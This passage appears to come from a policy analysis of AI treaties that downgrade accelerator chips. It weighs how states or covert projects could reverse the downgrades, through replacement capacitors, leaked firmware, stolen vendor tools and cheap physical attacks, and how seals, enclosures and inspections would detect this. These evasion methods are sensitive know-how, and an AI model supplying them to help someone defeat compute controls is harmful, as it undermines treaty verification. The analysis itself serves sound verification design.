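*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a similar problem with any agreement that builds its restrictions into the chips. A country that cheats has a head start because its rivals have not yet learned to remove the restrictions from their own chips. If the agreement relied only on monitoring, those rivals could abandon the rules the same day they caught the cheating. Board-level downgrades give a cheating country the same kind of head start, roughly equal to the preparation time.

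A simplified version of their calculation shows why the lead matters. Suppose that the present balance of power is worth 1 to a country, winning an AI race is worth 1.5, and losing it or causing a catastrophe is worth nothing. If the first country to break the treaty has a 75 per cent chance of winning, breaking it pays only when the risk of catastrophe is below about 11 per cent:

0.75 × 1.5 × (1 − 0.11) ≈ 1

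If a longer lead raised the chance of winning to 90 per cent, breaking the treaty would be worthwhile at any risk up to about 26 per cent. These values are invented, and real governments don't decide this way, but a longer lead makes cheating more attractive under almost any values. One remedy is for every party to keep a restoration plan ready, so that nobody gains much by preparing in secret, but everybody could then leave the treaty faster.

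### What a state has that a workshop lacks

Workshops depend on board designs that others have made or leaked. A government could assign the design work to engineers at graphics card and server companies, several of which are in China. It could also order circuit board plants and component makers to put its work first, whereas a workshop must wait its turn and pay the market price.

Nvidia's confidential documents and tools would save a state a great deal of time. Leaked circuit diagrams for the A100 helped one reviewer repair a CMP 170HX, and stolen Nvidia tools probably helped modders double the RTX 4090's memory. An intelligence service could get such material by recruiting Nvidia's employees or breaking into its suppliers. The United States could instead try to compel Nvidia's help, because Nvidia is an American company.

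A state can also tolerate losses that would put a workshop out of business. It might accept ruining 25,000 accelerators to restore 100,000 quickly, particularly if it thought it was in a race.

Testing would be easier too. Restored accelerators could go straight back into the servers they came from. At 38,000 a month, a full day of testing for each chip would occupy only about 160 eight-GPU servers at a time:

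38,000 ÷ 30 ÷ 8 ≈ 158

### What a state may still lack

More money and labour won't speed up the work if an essential part is scarce. Suppose inspectors have removed the NVSwitch chips from a stock of H100 servers, which use one switch for every two GPUs. If the state can salvage or smuggle 2,000 switches a month, it can restore the links of only 4,000 GPUs a month, however many factories it has. Restoring 100,000 GPUs would take 25 months.

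Undoing a board-level downgrade requires no new HBM, because the memory is still in the package. An HBM shortage matters when the state wants to replace accelerators it has ruined, since refitting HBM to a finished package remains impractical in volume.

If the downgrade includes restrictive firmware, a state would have to obtain or bypass the signing keys. Under a treaty between the United States and China, this would be harder for China, because the company with the keys to most of the restricted chips is American. Chinese negotiators could reasonably object that the chips in the United States were downgraded in name only.

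For licences on future chips, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) suggests requiring several independent parties to cooperate before anyone can use the keys. Different batches of chips would also have different keys, so one theft would not unlock them all. Chips already in service can get the same protection only if their existing firmware can support it.

### Covert and open attackers

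How strongly a limit must resist removal depends on who is trying to remove it and whether they mind getting caught. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses three settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and badly want to avoid discovery. In a covert one, they spend heavily but still want to stay hidden. In an open one, they spend very heavily and don't care whether they are discovered.

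Petrie's main attacker is a covert, non-state project with about $1 billion and expert staff that wants to unlock 10,000 or more chips. For 10,000 chips, that budget comes to $100,000 each, about three times what an H100 cost in 2025. Petrie also considers a more ambitious case, in which a state has the chips and attacks them openly. The state's experts may have helped design or manufacture the chips, and it may know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography.

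Either attacker could afford to undo a board-level downgrade. At the earlier illustrative cost of $1,500 per accelerator, including losses, $1 billion would pay to restore more than 600,000. The covert project would have more trouble hiding the work than paying for it. It would have to get thousands of accelerators out of monitored buildings, keep dozens of people quiet at each factory, and run the restored chips somewhere with a large power supply.

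Ansari argues that even states could not use the most precise physical attacks on a large scale. A well-equipped laboratory can cut into a die and edit its circuits, but doing so on thousands of chips would be economically implausible. Ansari sees a more serious threat in a state planting a weakness at a factory, which could compromise a whole production run.

The CMP 170HX suggests that cheaper physical attacks may be easier to scale. Each card took between one and 48 hours of repeated attempts with equipment costing about $10. If a similar weakness existed in a stock of 100,000 accelerators, 10,000 sets of equipment could attack them all in 20 days, even if each took 48 hours. Soldering would add time, and nobody has shown such a weakness in an H100. Still, the number of chips alone offers little protection against a slow attack that needs little attention.

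Petrie's design for future chips is meant to prevent this, though it can't protect chips that already exist. Thousands of small security circuits would be spread across the die, each controlling an essential operation and needing its own recent authorisation. An attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the circuits beside them. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 security circuits would take up about 0.5 per cent of a die as complex as the H100's. Ansari thinks 40,000 would be a tight limit once designers add defences against power measurements and voltage attacks.

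### Destroying or storing the removed parts

If a treaty body destroyed the parts that inspectors removed from the boards, the delay would depend on how easily the state could buy or make replacements. Restoring all the PCI Express lanes on a CMP 170HX takes 24 small capacitors, so 100,000 cards would need 2.4 million, a small order in the electronics industry. Even whole boards are replaceable, as the RTX 4090 conversion kits and third-party V100 carrier boards show.

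Destroying NVSwitches, or the switch trays of a rack-scale system, would cause a much longer delay because no workshop can make them. Inspectors should therefore destroy parts that only one company makes and that the state can't easily replace with another design.

The alternative is to store the parts. If the treaty ended by agreement, its members could restore their chips without paying for new parts. But a government could seize parts stored on its own territory, so they would have to be held abroad or by someone it couldn't overrule. Custody would also have to cover spare boards, unsold servers and the manufacturer's stock. Otherwise the state could use parts from those instead.

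### Protection at the package

Limits inside the package would be stronger, but inspectors have few ways to add them to finished chips. Scher and Thiergart mention making existing chips useful only for inference through a combination of firmware updates, better chip security and probably operating licences. All of these measures leave the die and the HBM intact. The CMP 170HX had most of its memory switched off in the package, but owners eventually got it back.

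With tamper response, a state could lose a chip by trying to undo its downgrade, because sensors in an enclosure would detect the tampering and trigger the chip's destruction. Petrie and Aarne suggest using charged capacitors to send a damaging voltage through the chip. This would work as a retrofit because it needs no changes to the die. A battery would keep the sensors working if the owner cut the power.

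The effect on a restoration programme could be severe. Suppose that half the chips survived the removal of their enclosures and that each factory handled 1,000 a month. Ten factories would then need 22 months to recover 100,000 chips, and would destroy another 100,000 in the process:

2 + 100,000 ÷ (10 × 1,000 × 0.5) = 22 months

It is unclear whether states would lose that many chips. According to Petrie and Aarne, IBM and a company called Private Machines sell four devices with the highest US government rating for tamper protection, and nobody has publicly broken any of them, although researchers broke an older IBM model. They think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, but at an unknown cost per device. A state might lose many chips while learning and very few afterwards.

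In another version, the enclosure's physical properties generate a secret key that the chip needs to decrypt its firmware. Cutting the enclosure open destroys the key. Petrie and Aarne point out that a state would need only one readable copy of the firmware, perhaps from a disloyal employee, to use on all its chips. The leaked firmware for the 48 GB RTX 4090 spread in a similar way.

Enclosures would also interfere with normal operation. Some accelerators give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and any opening for air or coolant gives an attacker a possible way in. Larger enclosures are simpler to design but harder to maintain. If an accelerator runs for two to five years before it needs repair, as industry sources in China estimated, a sealed rack of 72 would have between 14 and 36 failures a year. O'Gara and colleagues add that even rare false alarms would be a nuisance across thousands of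 chips. If each alarm destroyed an accelerator, owners would have a strong reason to oppose the system.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest a simpler idea, embedding components in materials that are hard to work with. A layer of tough resin would have made the CMP 170HX's missing capacitors much harder to replace. A determined repairer could still remove the resin, but doing so on 100,000 boards would slow every factory.

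The parties would also have to trust whoever made the protection. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side could build the enclosures for the other side's chips, since it would want those enclosures to be as strong as possible. They would not have each side build the other's licence-checking processors, because the maker might leave in a flaw that let it shut down the other side's chips.

### Seals, cameras and inspections

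The draft treaty requires members to update their registers of AI chips at least every 90 days. A state that had ten factories and had completed its preparations could restore about 114,000 chips between two updates, so registers alone would be too slow. Weekly inspections would limit the number restored between checks to nearly 9,000, or about 2,200 at the slower rate.

Inspectors could check a random sample instead of every chip. Aarne and Petrie give the probability of finding at least one altered device as

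1 − (1 − p)^n

where p is the share of devices that inspectors check and n is the number of altered ones. If they check 1 per cent of the stock, they have a 63 per cent chance of catching a state that has restored 100 chips, and a 99 per cent chance if it has restored 500. This only works if inspectors can recognise a restored chip, which is harder after a reversible software unlock than after board work.

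Seals could help between visits. Petrie and Aarne note that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but they doubt that anyone could defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's accelerators without detection. Cameras would make undetected tampering harder still, because board work usually requires removing the accelerator from its server.

The draft treaty would also make it hard to move chips to a factory, because members would have to give 14 days' notice of a transfer, wait for approval and let inspectors watch. Aarne and Petrie suggest that future chips could record when they were switched off, and that owners would have to explain the gaps.

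Unlocking chips can also push a cluster over a treaty's threshold. The draft treaty covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s or more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory. A hundred CMP 170HX cards have 800 GB in total as sold and 6,400 GB after the software unlock, so the same cards could be exempt one day and at five times the memory limit the next. The memory limit at least covers changes that a limit on computing power alone would miss. For example, it takes 48 standard RTX 4090s to exceed the draft's limits, but only 27 with 48 GB each.

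### Broken, surplus and missing chips

Under Article V of the draft treaty, members must treat a broken, defective or surplus AI chip as a working one until the treaty's technical body certifies its destruction. They may not destroy chips without supervision, and may not salvage or resell the components without permission.

Such a rule is necessary because repairers in Shenzhen can make many dead accelerators work again. If each accelerator needs repair every two to five years, a stock of 100,000 would produce 20,000 to 50,000 failures a year. A government that could strike these off its register and repair them would soon have enough chips for a secret data centre, even without declaring any working chips broken.

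The ban on salvage also cuts off a source of scarce parts, because dead servers contain NVSwitches, connectors and complete boards that a state could use to restore downgraded chips. But owners also need spare parts for permitted work, and without them they would have to scrap more accelerators. The technical body would have to approve routine repairs quickly and track each transferred part.

The rule would not help with chips that a state says it has lost. A government could let accelerators disappear from its records and blame theft or bad paperwork, which Aarne and Petrie call the "missing chips problem". If chips needed regular licences, the licensing body could refuse to renew them for missing chips, so an honest government could show that those chips were no longer usable. Most existing chips have no such system.

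### Downgrading, destroying or switching off

The main argument for downgrading chips is that it preserves much of their value. A treaty that cost its members less would be easier to negotiate and would give them less reason to leave.

A downgrade can also give other governments time to act. If restoring 100,000 accelerators requires pulling them out of monitored servers and running ten factories for months, inspectors will probably notice within the first few days. The draft treaty allows a range of responses, starting with diplomacy and sanctions. The extra time helps only if governments act on the warning, and a few months is not long for countries to agree on sanctions and for those sanctions to do economic damage.

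Scher and colleagues acknowledge the objection that keeping the chips makes a breakout, an open rush to build forbidden AI, too quick. If the world decommissioned its AI chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. That is far longer than any figure in the table above, but destroying the chips alone would give less time, because the factories could make more. Scher and colleagues still prefer to keep the chips, and are optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough.

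Switching chips off under supervision falls between the two. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes it as a last resort for states that don't trust other ways of monitoring chips. They could cut the power or physically disconnect the hardware, and inspectors from rival states could confirm it. Inspectors can check that a chip is off much more easily than they can check what a running chip is computing, but the owner loses the income from inference. A shutdown is also quicker to reverse than most board-level downgrades, since the owner only has to reconnect intact machines. A treaty could combine shutdown with downgrades by removing scarce parts from chips that are already off.

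The strongest case for destroying chips is that a country could secretly restore downgraded chips but not destroyed ones. If a country has 1,000,000 accelerators and a treaty cuts the training capacity of each to a tenth, it keeps the equivalent of 100,000. Secretly restoring 50,000 of them would add the equivalent of 45,000, an increase of 45 per cent. Without the treaty, 50,000 accelerators would have been only 5 per cent of its stock. The deeper the cut, the larger the relative gain from a small violation, and the more certain inspectors have to be that they would find it.

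However, destroying declared chips does nothing about chips that a country never declared. A country that destroyed 900,000 accelerators and kept the permitted 100,000 would still have 150,000 if it had hidden another 50,000. Those 50,000 would be just as great an advantage if the declared chips were downgraded instead of destroyed. Barnett warns that governments expecting restrictions may stockpile chips and may refuse to let inspectors into military data centres.
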